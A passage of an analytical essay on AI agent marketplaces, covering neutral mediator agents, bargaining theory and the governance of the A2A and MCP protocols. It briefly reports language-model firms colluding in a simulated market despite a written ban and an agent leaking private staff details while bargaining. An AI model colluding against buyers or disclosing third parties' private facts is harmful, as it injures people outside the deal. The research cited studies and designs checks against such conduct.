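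These participants could compare their results from all four runs side by side. Someone whose agent overpays by $2.45 on a real marketplace sees only one price. On the other hand, the ratings may partly reflect that a couple of dollars didn't matter much to people trading with their colleagues.

The experiment was small, the volunteers worked for the company that makes both models, and nobody had an incentive to train an agent to exploit the others. Much stronger models have since replaced both, so the dollar amounts don't reliably indicate the gap between agents today. The gap could be wider in a market where one side is a company that can pay for the best model available.

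A right of access would let shoppers bring the agents of their choice, but those with more money could still afford better ones. A marketplace could remove that inequality by giving everyone the same agent, as Anthropic did in two of its runs. On a commercial marketplace, though, the company providing that agent would profit when shoppers buy.

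## Neutral mediator agents and what neutrality would require

When a shopper's agent deals with a company's agent, each works for its own side, so the side with the weaker model can lose out. One proposed remedy is a mediator agent, which helps several parties reach an outcome without serving any one of them. For example, two friends' assistants could tell it what each friend wants from a holiday, and it could suggest an itinerary. Even if the mediator treats both friends alike, it still has to decide which itinerary is the best compromise.

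### Passing messages, proposing and deciding

Some mediators only pass messages between the parties. Others propose a settlement that the parties can refuse, and some choose a settlement and enforce it.

Passing messages gives a mediator the least power, though it can still affect the result by summarising a message badly or delivering one offer before another. A proposal has more influence, because the parties usually compare it with having no deal, not with the other proposals the mediator could have made. A mediator that decides has the most power, since the parties can't refuse the result once they have agreed to be bound. (An arbitrator also decides, but usually after a deal has gone wrong.)

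Game theorists make similar distinctions. *Strengthening Nash Equilibria* (2023) distinguishes mediators that only send signals to the players from those that can play on their behalf or promise them payments. *Robust Mediators in Large Games* (2015) studies mediators that recommend actions, which players may ignore. A "weak" mediator must rely on what players report about themselves, while a "strong" one can verify it.

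Most mediators between buyers and sellers would be weak in this sense. AP2's signed mandates don't change that, because a signed spending limit of $100 proves only that the buyer signed that number, and she might have been willing to pay $130.

### A mediator that plays for both sides

The game theorists Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz developed the idea of a mediator that acts for any player who lets it. Players can always act for themselves instead.

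Suppose two neighbouring hotels would both benefit from a shuttle bus, and each must decide whether to help pay for it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. A mediator offers to decide for any hotel that delegates to it. If both hotels delegate, it will have both pay. If only one does, it will have that hotel refuse to pay. The table uses the payoffs from *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026), with the first hotel's payoff listed first.

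| | Second hotel pays | Second hotel refuses | Second hotel delegates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First hotel pays | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| First hotel refuses | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| First hotel delegates | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

Without the mediator, both hotels refuse and get 1 each. With it, they get 2 each if both delegate. Delegating is never worse for a hotel than refusing, and it is better if the other hotel delegates too. Because a hotel gains nothing by delegating alone, both may still refuse, so the mediator makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

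Tewolde and colleagues tried this with six language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, in four games of this kind. Each agent designed a mediator, and the group then chose one by approval voting, with ties broken at random. On a scale where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates, the average was 0.07 without a mediator and 0.70 with one. It reached 1.00 when the researchers simulated users switching to whichever models did best. GPT-4o, the oldest model, scored only 0.24 with a mediator and often failed to delegate.

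The agents in these games knew everybody's payoffs and the mediator's full plan. Three of the four games were also symmetric, meaning the players had the same options and payoffs. *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023) cites a proof by Monderer and Tennenholtz that every symmetric game has a mediator that achieves the highest total payoff and that all players have a reason to use. An airline and a traveller have different options and different things to lose, so the proof doesn't cover them.

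Ivanov and colleagues trained mediators for a wider range of games, with the goal of maximizing the total reward of the agents that committed to them. With that goal alone, agents sometimes refused to commit because the mediator's plan didn't suit them or because they could exploit those that committed. The researchers had to add constraints that gave each agent a reason to join.

The mediator in *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) is more cautious and changes the plan only if no agent that delegated ends up worse off. In one example, it moves a diner to a restaurant with spare capacity, which helps that diner and one other and harms nobody who delegated. Few people would object to this, but the rule doesn't determine which improvement to make when several are available and favour different people.

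### What no mediator can do for a buyer and a seller

A mediator for a sale faces a harder problem than the hotels' mediator, because it doesn't know what the item is worth to either side. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* that this limits what any mediator can achieve.

They considered one seller with one indivisible object and one buyer. Each knows what the object is worth to them but knows only the range and probabilities of the other's value. The two values are independent, every value in each range is possible, and the ranges overlap, so sometimes a sale is worthwhile and sometimes it isn't. Both people are risk neutral and value each extra dollar equally. Under these assumptions, no procedure can do all of the following:

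- give both sides a reason to report their values honestly
- leave neither side expecting to lose by taking part
- produce a sale whenever the buyer values the object more, and only then
- work without money from outside

The result also covers procedures in which people bluff. If a procedure leads people to bluff predictably, a mediator could ask for their true values and bluff for them, with the same outcome. Confidentiality doesn't help either, because the theorem holds even when both sides report in secret. The seller has a reason to exaggerate because her report affects the price, even if the buyer never sees it.

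Suppose a used bicycle could be worth anything from 0 to 100 to each side, with every value equally likely. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that the best possible procedure produces a sale only when the buyer values the bicycle at least 25 more than the seller does. In a simple procedure that achieves this, both sides name a price at the same time and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. In equilibrium, the seller asks for two-thirds of her value plus 25, and the buyer offers two-thirds of his value plus about 8.

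If the bicycle is worth 60 to the seller and 100 to the buyer, she asks for 65, he offers 75, and they trade at 70. If it is worth only 80 to him, he offers about 62 and there is no sale, although a price of 70 would have left both better off.

This procedure misses about 44% of the worthwhile sales, but those sales offer the smallest gains, so only about 16% of the total gain is lost. A mediator could recover the lost gain with a subsidy averaging 16.7 per negotiation, but that is as much as the average gain when every worthwhile sale goes through.

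The theorem doesn't apply if its assumptions fail. If everyone knows that the buyer's value is above 70 and the seller's is below it, a fixed price of 70 always works. Myerson and Satterthwaite also give an example with only two possible values on each side, where a fixed price is efficient too. Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, show that efficient trade is possible if people are sufficiently averse to risk, or if their wealth affects their choices enough. A more intelligent mediator could do better only by learning the values in some way other than asking, and that ability would give it a great deal of power over both sides.

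### Three impartial rules with three different answers

Even a mediator that knew exactly what everyone wants would need a rule for choosing. Suppose two friends, Ana and Ben, are planning a holiday together and have three possible itineraries. Each outcome has a utility for each friend, a number that measures how much that friend values it. If they can't agree, they stay at home and both get 0.

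| Itinerary | Ana | Ben | Sum | Product | Worse-off person gets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 10 | 2 | 12 | 20 | 2 |
| Q | 7 | 4 | 11 | 28 | 4 |
| R | 5 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 5 |

A utilitarian mediator chooses P, which has the largest sum. A mediator that follows John Nash's bargaining rule multiplies the two people's gains over having no deal and chooses Q, which has the largest product. One that does the best it can for the worse-off person chooses R.

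All three rules are impartial, because each would give Ana what it now gives Ben if the two swapped places. The mediator also cannot rule out any itinerary as wasteful, since moving from any one to another makes somebody worse off. Ivanov and colleagues call a mediator fair if each agent using it expects at least what it would get alone, and P, Q and R all pass that test. A mediator could therefore favour neither side and still give Ben 2, 4 or 5, depending on which formula its developer chose.

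Now suppose Ben could travel with another friend instead, and that trip would be worth 2 to him. Under Nash's rule, the mediator subtracts 2 from each of Ben's utilities before multiplying. P scores 10 × 0 = 0, Q scores 7 × 2 = 14 and R scores 5 × 3 = 15, so the mediator now chooses R instead of Q. The three itineraries are the same as before, but Ben gets a better holiday and Ana a worse one because Ben could travel with someone else.

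There is a case for this, because Ben can walk away and a settlement that ignores his alternative may not hold. If his alternative were worth 3, he would reject P. But people with money or connections generally have better alternatives, so Nash's rule gives them better settlements. A marketplace's rules can also change these alternatives. If it holds a buyer's deposit for a month whenever talks fail, a buyer who needs the money has a worse alternative and will get a worse settlement.

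The rules also differ in the information they need. Utility has no natural unit, so Ben could equally have tripled his scores for holidays P, Q and R to 6, 12 and 15.

| Rule | Original numbers | Ben can get 2 without a deal | Ben's scores tripled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest sum | P | P | R |
| Largest Nash product | Q | R | Q |
| Best for the worse-off person | R | R | Q |

To add utilities, the mediator must know that one unit means the same to Ana as to Ben. To identify the worse-off person, it must compare their overall levels. Nash's rule requires neither comparison, because tripling Ben's scores triples the product for every option and leaves the ranking unchanged. *Thirteen Ways to Split a Cake*, from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, explains that a rule unaffected by separate changes to each person's units or starting point is usually understood to make no comparisons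 between people.

That makes Nash's rule attractive for software, which can't measure happiness. But the rule can't adjust if Ben really does care three times as much. Using money as the common unit would let a mediator compare the friends, but it would give a rich friend's wishes more weight, because a rich friend can offer $500 for a sea view more easily than a poor one.

### The Habermas Machine

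*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known AI mediator, the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Members of a small group each wrote their opinion on a social or political question. The system drafted statements that the whole group might endorse, then revised them in response to the members' criticisms.

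In experiments with a total of 5,734 participants, Tessler and colleagues found that people preferred the AI mediator's statements to those of human mediators and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were less divided after the AI mediation, but simply sharing opinions didn't have this effect.

The researchers trained the system to maximise the group's approval ratings, which is a choice of rule, like choosing between P, Q and R. Approval is a reasonable goal for a joint statement, but a vague statement can win approval by avoiding the disagreement. Approval ratings also give little guidance on who should give up what, because participants lose almost nothing by signing a statement.

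A post in Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts the statistical findings but argues that AI should support the human side of deliberation. People who work out a compromise face to face may learn to trust each other, and a good statement written by a machine doesn't replace that trust. This objection is weaker for transactions such as booking a hotel.

### Mediating a sale between two people

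In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, Yang and Nyarko (2026) tested a mediator for private deals. They paired adults in the United States to negotiate the sale of a fictional web domain from a geography teacher to a small business owner. In half of the experiment, the pair's agreement was final. In the other half, GPT-4.1 then interviewed each side in confidence and proposed a replacement agreement, which took effect only if both sides accepted it.

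Both sides accepted in 65 of 75 pairs. One side refused in nine pairs, and both refused in one. People who had the mediator rated their satisfaction with the final agreement at 5.64 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.90 for those who didn't.

The mediator came in after the two sides had agreed on a price, which gave them a reason to be open with it. Before the price is set, a buyer with an urgent deadline should hide it, because the seller could hold out for more. Afterwards she can reveal it safely, and the seller may turn out to want a quick sale too. If the mediator's proposal fails, the first agreement stands, so neither side loses what it has already won.

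The mediator mostly avoided deciding who should get more. It left the price unchanged in 73 of the 75 pairs and added terms such as payment dates and help with the transfer. This is a sensible way to be neutral, but it preserves whatever advantage the better negotiator gained in the first round. Someone who expects a mediator to improve the other terms might also bargain harder over the price.

The experiment had a single scenario, and participants could earn at most $6. Yang and Nyarko acknowledge that some of the extra satisfaction may have come from the attention of being interviewed or from hearing the offer described as good for both sides. They didn't measure how much the new terms were worth to participants. Still, the acceptance rate is high compared with results from earlier software for improving deals already made. In a 2016 study they cite, only 21 of 163 pairs with an inefficient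 deal improved it. People using that system had to reopen negotiations themselves, whereas GPT-4.1 drafted the new terms.

### Mediating between AI agents

A mediator that knew both sides' priorities could in principle find trades that agents miss when they bargain alone. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) found that language models bargaining without a mediator could work out what the other side valued, but didn't reliably use this to get a better deal. The final terms depended heavily on the opening offers and much less on what each side cared about.

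Evidence that current models can do this is mixed. *ProMediate* (2025) compared a generic mediator with one designed for social skill, both running on GPT-4.1, in multi-party negotiations of varying difficulty. The generic mediator scored higher on mediation effectiveness in three of the four settings, and the social one scored higher when the parties tended to avoid conflict. The best score was only about 2%.

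*Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025) used language models to simulate legal disputes. In a sample of 100 cases, giving the parties more turns to bargain slightly increased the number of settlements but barely changed how satisfied the parties were or how likely they were to go to court. The simulation also showed signs of surface-level consensus, in which parties agree outwardly without changing their minds. A marketplace that judged its mediator by the share of talks ending in agreement would miss this.

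Both studies are weak evidence about what a mediator could do today, because they used models that are now well behind the best. Measuring success by agreement is still a problem with better models, and may become a bigger one if a more persuasive mediator can talk people into deals they later regret.

### When both parties gain and somebody else loses

In the hotel example, cooperating meant paying for a bus. The same payoffs could describe two hotels deciding whether to keep their prices high. A mediator that acts impartially for both would then help them overcharge their guests. Tewolde and colleagues call this collusion and warn that their work could be used for it.

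A mediator that protects guests has to act against the wishes of both hotels. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested an enforcement system that could do something like this. In their simulation, two companies run by language models chose how much of each of two products to make every round. The companies could collude by each specialising in a different product.

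The researchers compared three versions of the market, with 90 runs of each. The first had no rule against collusion, and the second had a written ban in the agents' instructions. The third had a "governance graph", a public file that lists the statuses a company can have (active, warned, fined or suspended) and the conditions for moving between them. Ordinary code watched the market for signs of collusion, imposed the penalties and recorded them in a permanent log. Fines started at 35% of a round's profits and rose to 100%.

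Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs with no rule, 44.4% with the written ban and 5.6% with the governance graph. The written ban had no reliable effect, and one pair of identical models colluded more with the ban than without it.

The penalties work if the chance of being caught multiplied by the size of the penalty is at least as large as the profit from colluding. If collusion earns an extra $100 and the system catches half of it, the penalty has to be at least $200. The researchers chose these numbers, and the level of specialisation that counts as suspicious, by testing several designs and keeping one that reduced severe collusion. That is good practice in an experiment, but in a real market, whoever chose them would be deciding how much to protect buyers at the risk of fining companies that had specialised for honest reasons.

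Publishing the file lets a company see why it was fined and lets outsiders criticise the thresholds, but it doesn't make the thresholds neutral. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also note that companies could learn to stay just inside a fixed threshold.

### Who appoints, pays for and checks the mediator

A hotel chain might use a mediator thousands of times a year, while a guest uses it once. If the chain appoints the mediator, the mediator's developer has a reason to please the chain, and a guest who suspects bias has only one case as evidence. A marketplace could appoint the mediator instead, but it may earn more from one side than the other.

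How a mediator is paid matters even when it favours neither side. A commission on the price rewards it for high prices, and a fee for each completed deal rewards it for pushing people into deals they should refuse. Myerson and Satterthwaite work out how a broker would act if it only wanted to maximise its own profit. In the bicycle example, it would arrange a sale only if the buyer valued the bicycle at least 50 more than the seller did, twice the gap under the best procedure. Half of the possible gain from trade would be lost, and the broker would keep half of the rest. The buyer and seller would share the remaining quarter, even though the broker treats them identically.

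A flat fee that both sides pay whatever the outcome would remove most of these incentives. But the fee would discourage people from using a mediator for small purchases, so a marketplace might offer the service for free and recover the cost elsewhere.

Legal scholars disagree about whether a company can be loyal to both its users and its shareholders. Yang and Nyarko think this conflict matters less for a mediator that serves two people in one transaction and doesn't make money from their information. Their experimental mediator met both conditions. A commercial mediator would have to promise to meet them, and someone would have to check that it did.

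An auditor could run the same case twice with the parties' names and roles swapped. If the settlement doesn't swap too, the mediator is biased. But this test can't show whether the mediator's rule is a good one, since a mediator that always chose P or always chose R would pass. A language model mediator may have no explicit rule to examine. Yang and Nyarko told their model to improve the deal for both sides, which leaves open how to share the improvement.

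Auditing also conflicts with confidentiality, because an auditor checking whether the mediator used Ben's secrets against him has to see them. Under A2A, a mediator would be a remote agent that both sides contact separately. The standard Agent Card has no field for the mediator's rule or auditor, just as it has none for commissions.

The parties also have to reveal a lot, and each rule gives them a reason to lie in a different way. If the mediator chooses the option with the largest total score, Ben gains by exaggerating how much he cares, because tripling his scores changes the choice from P to R. Under Nash's rule, that exaggeration doesn't help him, but he has a reason to invent another friend to travel with. Under the rule that favours the worse-off person, he gains by making himself seem worse off than he is.

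### Consent, choice and secrecy

The parties can agree on a rule in advance, which gives defenders of mediators a good answer to the charge that every rule is partial to someone. Suppose Ana and Ben expect to take many holidays together and are equally likely to be in either position each time. Each would average 6 if the mediator always chose itineraries like P, 5.5 with Q and 5 with R. Both would do best with a rule that picks the largest sum, including whoever gets the worse holiday this year.

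This works less well for a shopper and a store, because the shopper is never in the store's position. If she always gets Ben's payoffs, she should prefer R from the start. Her consent also means less if the rule is buried in terms she must accept before buying anything. Publishing the rule would still help, because her agent could read it and warn her.

People could also choose among competing mediators. A mediator with a reputation for favouring hotels would lose guests, so competition should remove obvious bias. However, both sides have to use the same mediator, so they must negotiate over which one to use. If Ana prefers a mediator that maximises the sum and Ben prefers one that helps the worse-off person, they are arguing about P and R again. The side that can more easily walk away will probably get its choice.

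Cryptography can limit what the mediator learns. With secure multi-party computation, Ana's and Ben's agents could together calculate the outcome of an agreed rule without revealing their utilities to each other or to anyone else. *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (2007) studies the limits of replacing a trusted mediator when some participants may collude or behave unpredictably. Two parties face a particular difficulty because one may learn the result and leave before the other learns it.

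Keeping offers secret doesn't make people report their true values, and Myerson and Satterthwaite's limit still applies to a cryptographic mediator. The outcome can also reveal information that was hidden during the calculation. In the bicycle sale at 70, the seller knows she asked for 65 and that the price was the midpoint, so the buyer must have offered 75. If he followed the equilibrium strategy, she can work out that the bicycle was worth exactly 100 to him, which would help her if she sold him another.

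## Who writes the protocols and who can change them

Some of the gaps in A2A need only a small fix, such as adding a field for commissions to the Agent Card. Anyone can propose this change, but only eight companies can vote to add it. The foundation that hosts A2A has its own group of eight leading companies, and only three companies belong to both groups. The foundation also hosts MCP, where two people make the final decisions.

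### A2A's steering committee

When Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation in June 2025, the foundation promised that the protocol would "remain vendor neutral" (Linux Foundation, 2025). Seven companies founded the project: Amazon Web Services (AWS), Cisco, Google, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow. IBM, which merged its rival Agent Communication Protocol into A2A that August, has since joined them.

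These eight companies make up A2A's technical steering committee, which oversees the specification and its releases. Under A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Governance*, each company appoints one employee and can replace that person. The committee aims for consensus. If it has to vote, each member has one vote, and a meeting needs at least four of the eight members to make decisions. If only four attend, three companies could pass most kinds of decision, while an electronic vote needs five.

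A2A released version 1.0 under this committee in March 2026. On 17 August it moved to the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), a fund within the Linux Foundation. The move seems to have left the committee's eight seats unchanged. Neither AAIF's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) nor A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) mentions a change to them, and Forkast reports that A2A and MCP keep separate steering committees.

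The committee's rules describe the current arrangement as a startup phase and call for a "steady state" from December 2026, 18 months after the project began. The current members decide what that will be. They could hold elections or give seats to the technical leads of A2A's subprojects, but they are also free to keep a system much like the present one. As of early December, they don't appear to have announced a decision.

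A consumer group that wanted to add the commission field could make its case on GitHub, where the project discusses significant changes, and attend the committee's meetings, which are meant to be open to the public. If the committee said no, the group could publish the field as an extension, which A2A Protocol's *Extension and Protocol Binding Governance* lets anyone do. But an extension needs the committee's recommendation to become official, and no seller has to adopt an unofficial one. The committee's members mostly sell software to businesses, and those businesses would be the ones disclosing their commissions. The committee might still accept the field, but the people who would benefit most from it have no vote.

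### The foundation's eight platinum members

The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) sells membership in tiers. Its charter caps the top tier, platinum, at eight members, according to an analysis by Bucknall and colleagues. AWS, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have held all eight places since the foundation launched in December 2025. The foundation still lists a platinum price of $350,000 but marks the tier "Not Available".

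Each platinum member appoints one person to the governing board, which controls the budget and reviews proposals for new projects, and one to the technical committee, which oversees the foundation's technical vision. Gold members pay $200,000 each and together elect one board member, currently Zhong Wu of Shopify, but have no seat on the technical committee. Silver and associate members have no seat on either body.

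Most of the companies on A2A's committee are only gold members of the foundation. NinjaTech AI, also a member, lists Cisco, IBM, Salesforce and SAP in that tier. *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026) reports that ServiceNow joined that tier in February 2026.

| Companies | Seat on A2A's steering committee | Seat on the AAIF's board |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AWS, Google, Microsoft | One each | One each |
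| Cisco, IBM, Salesforce, SAP, ServiceNow | One each | One, shared with all other gold members |
| Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, OpenAI | None | One each |

Companies evidently think such seats are worth having. Fempel (2026) explains in *SAP at the Agentic AI Foundation* that SAP joined within days of the launch because the rules "are being written right now" and it didn't want to catch up later. SAP has a vote on A2A's message format but only a share of one seat on the board of the foundation that hosts it.

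The foundation had fewer than 40 members at its launch and more than 250 by August, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026). The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced that it had 305 by October. All the newcomers joined below the platinum tier.

During the foundation's first three years, any platinum member that contributed a project can also veto changes to the charter, new policies, a higher cap on platinum membership and the admission of more projects. Bucknall and colleagues say Anthropic, Block and OpenAI have this power. On their reading, any of the three could have blocked A2A's admission in August. They don't include Google, presumably because it had already given A2A to the Linux Foundation.

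The veto should expire in December 2028, but the cap has no end date. If the board is the body that amends the charter, the eight companies that benefit from the cap will have eight of the nine votes on whether to lift it.

### Other Linux Foundation funds

The Linux Foundation commonly sells board seats, so the AAIF isn't unusual in that respect. Bucknall and colleagues compare it with two other Linux Foundation funds, the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts software for running applications across many computers, and the PyTorch Foundation, which hosts a toolkit for building AI models. The AAIF gives ordinary members less say than either.

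| | AAIF | CNCF | PyTorch Foundation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limit on platinum members | Eight | None | None |
| Gold seats on the board | One in total | One per five members, up to three | One per three members |
| Silver seats on the board | None | One per ten members, up to three | One per ten members, up to three |
| Other seats on the board | None | Chairs of the technical and user bodies, and two elected developers | One for associate members and one for the technical council |
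| Who fills the main technical body? | Platinum members | The board, users, project maintainers and the body itself, by election | Platinum and gold members and the hosted projects |

If a foundation had 30 gold members, which is probably fewer than the AAIF has, CNCF's formula would give them three board seats and PyTorch's would give them ten. In July 2026, Shopify bought a platinum membership in the PyTorch Foundation and gained seats on both the board and the technical council (Lagonsin, 2026, *Shopify joins PyTorch Foundation as Platinum member*). The AAIF's cap on platinum members would have prevented Shopify from doing the same there, however much it offered to pay.

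CNCF also has a separate board for "end users", organisations that use its software internally and don't sell it. CNCF's charter lists neutrality as a value and rejects "pay-to-play" decisions. The AAIF's charter has no equivalent section, and Bucknall and colleagues found no policy on conflicts of interest.

Individual projects can go further. Istio, a CNCF project that manages traffic between pieces of software, gives nine seats on its steering committee to the companies that contribute the most and four to the community, according to its *2026 Steering Committee Election*. Project members fill the community seats each year by ranked vote, and only candidates from companies without a contribution seat can stand. Istio announced that the 2026 winners included an independent developer and an employee of GEICO, a car insurer. Only five candidates stood for the four seats, so there was little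 competition, but A2A's committee could copy the method when it decides on its long-term structure.

### MCP's lead maintainers

Unlike in A2A, seats in MCP's governance belong to individuals, who keep them if they change employer. Two lead maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, hold the top positions. Under the governance rules on the Model Context Protocol website, they can veto any decision by the other maintainers, and they appoint and remove the core maintainers, who steer the specification. The project calls them benevolent dictators for life, a common, half-joking term in open-source software.

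Bucknall and colleagues report that MCP's lead maintainers are appointed for life and that the community cannot remove them. A lead maintainer can step down, as MCP's co-inventor Justin Spahr-Summers has done. PyTorch has a similar post, but a supermajority of its core maintainers can remove the person who holds it.

Only MCP's two lead maintainers can propose changes to its governance. Bucknall and colleagues conclude from this that any decision to make the project more accountable rests with those two people. They are right that the two control whether a reform starts, but two-thirds of the core maintainers must also approve it. This may be a weak check, since the lead maintainers can remove core maintainers who vote against them.

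The personal seats haven't produced much independence from the large companies so far. When Bucknall and colleagues checked in October 2026, every lead and core maintainer worked for one of the AAIF's eight platinum members. One of MCP's lead maintainers also chaired the AAIF's technical committee, and a core maintainer represented a platinum member on both that committee and the board.

Bucknall and colleagues are concerned that leaders could abuse this power by favouring their employers' products or blocking features that would help competitors, and that outsiders would have no way to remove them if they did. They don't accuse anyone of having done so.

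These findings apply to MCP and the AAIF, not to A2A. Nobody on A2A's committee has a lifetime post or a personal veto, and Google has one of the eight votes. But A2A shares one weakness with MCP, in that contributors can't vote out the people who run the protocol.

### How the IETF fills its top posts

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains most of the internet's core protocols, has no members and sells no seats. Anyone can join a working group, and the groups decide by rough consensus, often judged by asking people in the room to hum. In 1992 the computer scientist David Clark summed up the IETF's culture as "We reject: kings, presidents and voting."

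Its most unusual feature is how it chooses leaders. Each year it draws ten people at random from volunteers who have participated recently enough, for example by attending three of the last five meetings. These ten form a nominating committee, which appoints people to the bodies that approve standards, set long-term technical direction and run the administration. No more than two of the ten may have the same main employer, so a company that employs a third of the volunteers can't dominate the committee by chance.

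The leaders mostly serve two-year terms. If 20 eligible participants sign a petition to remove one of them, the IETF draws a recall committee in much the same way, and a three-fourths majority of that committee can dismiss the leader.

| | A2A | MCP | IETF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who chooses the leaders? | Eight companies | The lead maintainers | A randomly drawn committee |
| How long do they serve? | Until their company replaces them | No fixed term | Mostly two years |
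| Can contributors remove them? | No | No | Yes, through a recall |

Defenders of the AAIF can fairly point out that the IETF also has a problem with corporate influence. Participants formally speak for themselves, but technology companies pay many of them to take part full-time. Bucknall and colleagues cite an analysis which found that the most influential tenth of contributors wrote between 32% and 42% of the IETF's draft standards from 2010 to 2019. They also cite critics who say that the IETF's confrontational style drives away non-profit groups.

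The IETF's random draw mostly selects company employees because most of the people in the pool are company employees, so the procedure does little for people who don't participate. It does protect participants from one another, because an engineer at a small firm has the same chance of being drawn as one at Google, and a leader who favours an employer too openly risks losing the post. A2A and MCP could adopt both protections without copying the rest of the IETF.

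### Input, throughput and output legitimacy

Political scientists distinguish kinds of legitimacy that apply to these arrangements. Fritz Scharpf, writing about the European Union, separated input legitimacy from output legitimacy. Rules have input legitimacy if the people subject to them had a say in making them, and output legitimacy if they serve those people well. Vivien Schmidt added throughput legitimacy, which depends on whether the process between input and output is open and accountable.

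If a benevolent expert wrote excellent rules without consulting anyone, the rules would have output legitimacy but no input legitimacy. A committee that consulted everyone but then decided in secret would lack throughput legitimacy.

Bucknall and colleagues apply these terms to MCP and the AAIF. Open contributions may improve MCP's input legitimacy, but the platinum cap and restricted board seats reduce the AAIF's. Developing MCP in public helps its throughput legitimacy, but having no way to hold its leaders accountable hurts it. They do not judge output legitimacy.

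A2A looks similar to MCP on input, because anyone can contribute but only eight companies vote. Its throughput is somewhat better, since no individual can override the committee. Its output is mixed. The protocol protects a traveller's private budget by letting her agent keep its memory hidden, but it gives her no standard way to find out who pays the other agent.

The AAIF calls its governance neutral, and between vendors this is accurate. When it announced A2A's arrival, it argued that 150 partner organisations, including direct competitors, would stay together only if no single participant were in control. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics*, most of whose authors work for Microsoft, likewise values the AAIF as a neutral setting that prevents the field from splitting into incompatible products. Anthropic alone controlled MCP before December 2025, so the present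 arrangement is an improvement. But it doesn't ensure neutrality between vendors and their customers. Competing vendors could share power evenly and still agree that customers don't need to know about commissions.

### People without a seat

None of these bodies reserves a seat for consumers. A consumer charity could join the AAIF for free as an associate, take part in its working groups and propose new ones, but associates have no vote and no place on the board. The Gates Foundation joined as a gold member in October 2026, so it can vote for the one board member whom gold members elect. It is the closest to a public-interest member with a vote, but it works mainly on global health and poverty.

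Companies do have some reason to look after consumers, who can switch to another assistant if theirs serves them badly. This works when people notice the harm, but in Anthropic's office market, people whose agents got worse prices mostly didn't notice.

People affected by somebody else's agent can't even protect themselves by switching to a better one. The owner of a small guesthouse may lose bookings because travellers' agents favour faster replies. In the *MAGPIE* example, an agent bargaining for a team revealed private facts about the team's staff, who weren't using it.

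Giving such people a vote would be hard, since nearly everyone could qualify. It might be more practical to give a seat to organisations that already represent them, such as consumer associations and trade unions, and to fund their attendance. One vote among nine would rarely change an outcome, but someone in the meeting would at least be responsible for asking how a missing field affects buyers.

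### Does security need concentrated authority?

One argument for the current structures is that agent protocols are changing fast and have serious security problems, so someone has to be able to act. Bucknall and colleagues concede that concentrated power could be beneficial, or even necessary, for MCP's security, because leaders can impose protections that a large group would argue about for years. Forkast makes the related argument that governing A2A and MCP together helps security patches spread faster.

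Small groups can produce standards quickly. In January 2026, less than two months after the AAIF's launch, OpenAI and Anthropic released MCP Apps, a joint standard for showing interactive forms and dashboards inside a chat. Nalley, an Amazon employee who chairs the foundation's board, credits the foundation's neutral governance for the release. The two companies also built on earlier software.

Leaders who can impose a security measure can also decline to. In April 2026 the company OX Security reported that anyone able to alter an application's MCP settings could run commands on the user's computer. One proposed remedy was for applications to launch only verified tool servers. Anthropic replied that MCP assumes the settings are trustworthy, so the application's developer is responsible for protecting them. An update to MCP's security policy clarified this position.

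There was a case for that answer, because the fix would have stopped every existing server of this type from launching until its author changed it. But it was also a decision about who bears a risk, and the users an attack would harm had no part in it.

A project can act quickly without appointing its leaders for life. It can let a few people issue urgent patches and still let contributors vote them out later. PyTorch has a single strong leader who can be removed, and the need for quick security work doesn't explain why MCP couldn't do the same.

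### Contributing and forking

Another reply is that anyone who dislikes the rules can help change them or leave. The Agentic AI Foundation counts 1,289 contributors to A2A from 262 organisations, so the project is open to outside work. A contributor can write a new feature, argue for it and sometimes persuade the committee. This is often enough for a technical improvement that harms nobody, but it is less useful for a rule that would cost the voting companies money.

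Leaving means copying the code and specification and developing them separately (forking), which the licences of both protocols allow. GitHub shows 733 forks of A2A, but not all of these are rivals, since developers routinely fork a project just to prepare a small correction.

Forking has worked before. In late 2014, developers who were unhappy with one company's control of Node.js, a popular programming tool, forked it as io.js. The two versions merged in 2015 under a foundation with more open governance. However, a developer could switch to io.js without others doing the same, because it ran most of the same programs.

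A protocol is harder to leave because it is only useful if others use it too. Suppose a traveller values each company her agent can reach at 1 under A2A and at 1.2 under a fork with better rules. If 150 companies use A2A, about the number of organisations that back it, she is better off switching only if more than 125 of them also use the fork, and the first person to switch can't reach any.

An agent could support both A2A and the fork, which would make the fork much easier to adopt. The traveller would then use the fork's better rules with sellers that support them and A2A with the rest. But a seller that earns secret commissions has no reason to adopt a protocol that reveals them. So a compatible fork could succeed if its improvement helps both sides, as better error messages would, but still fail if the improvement protects one side from the other.

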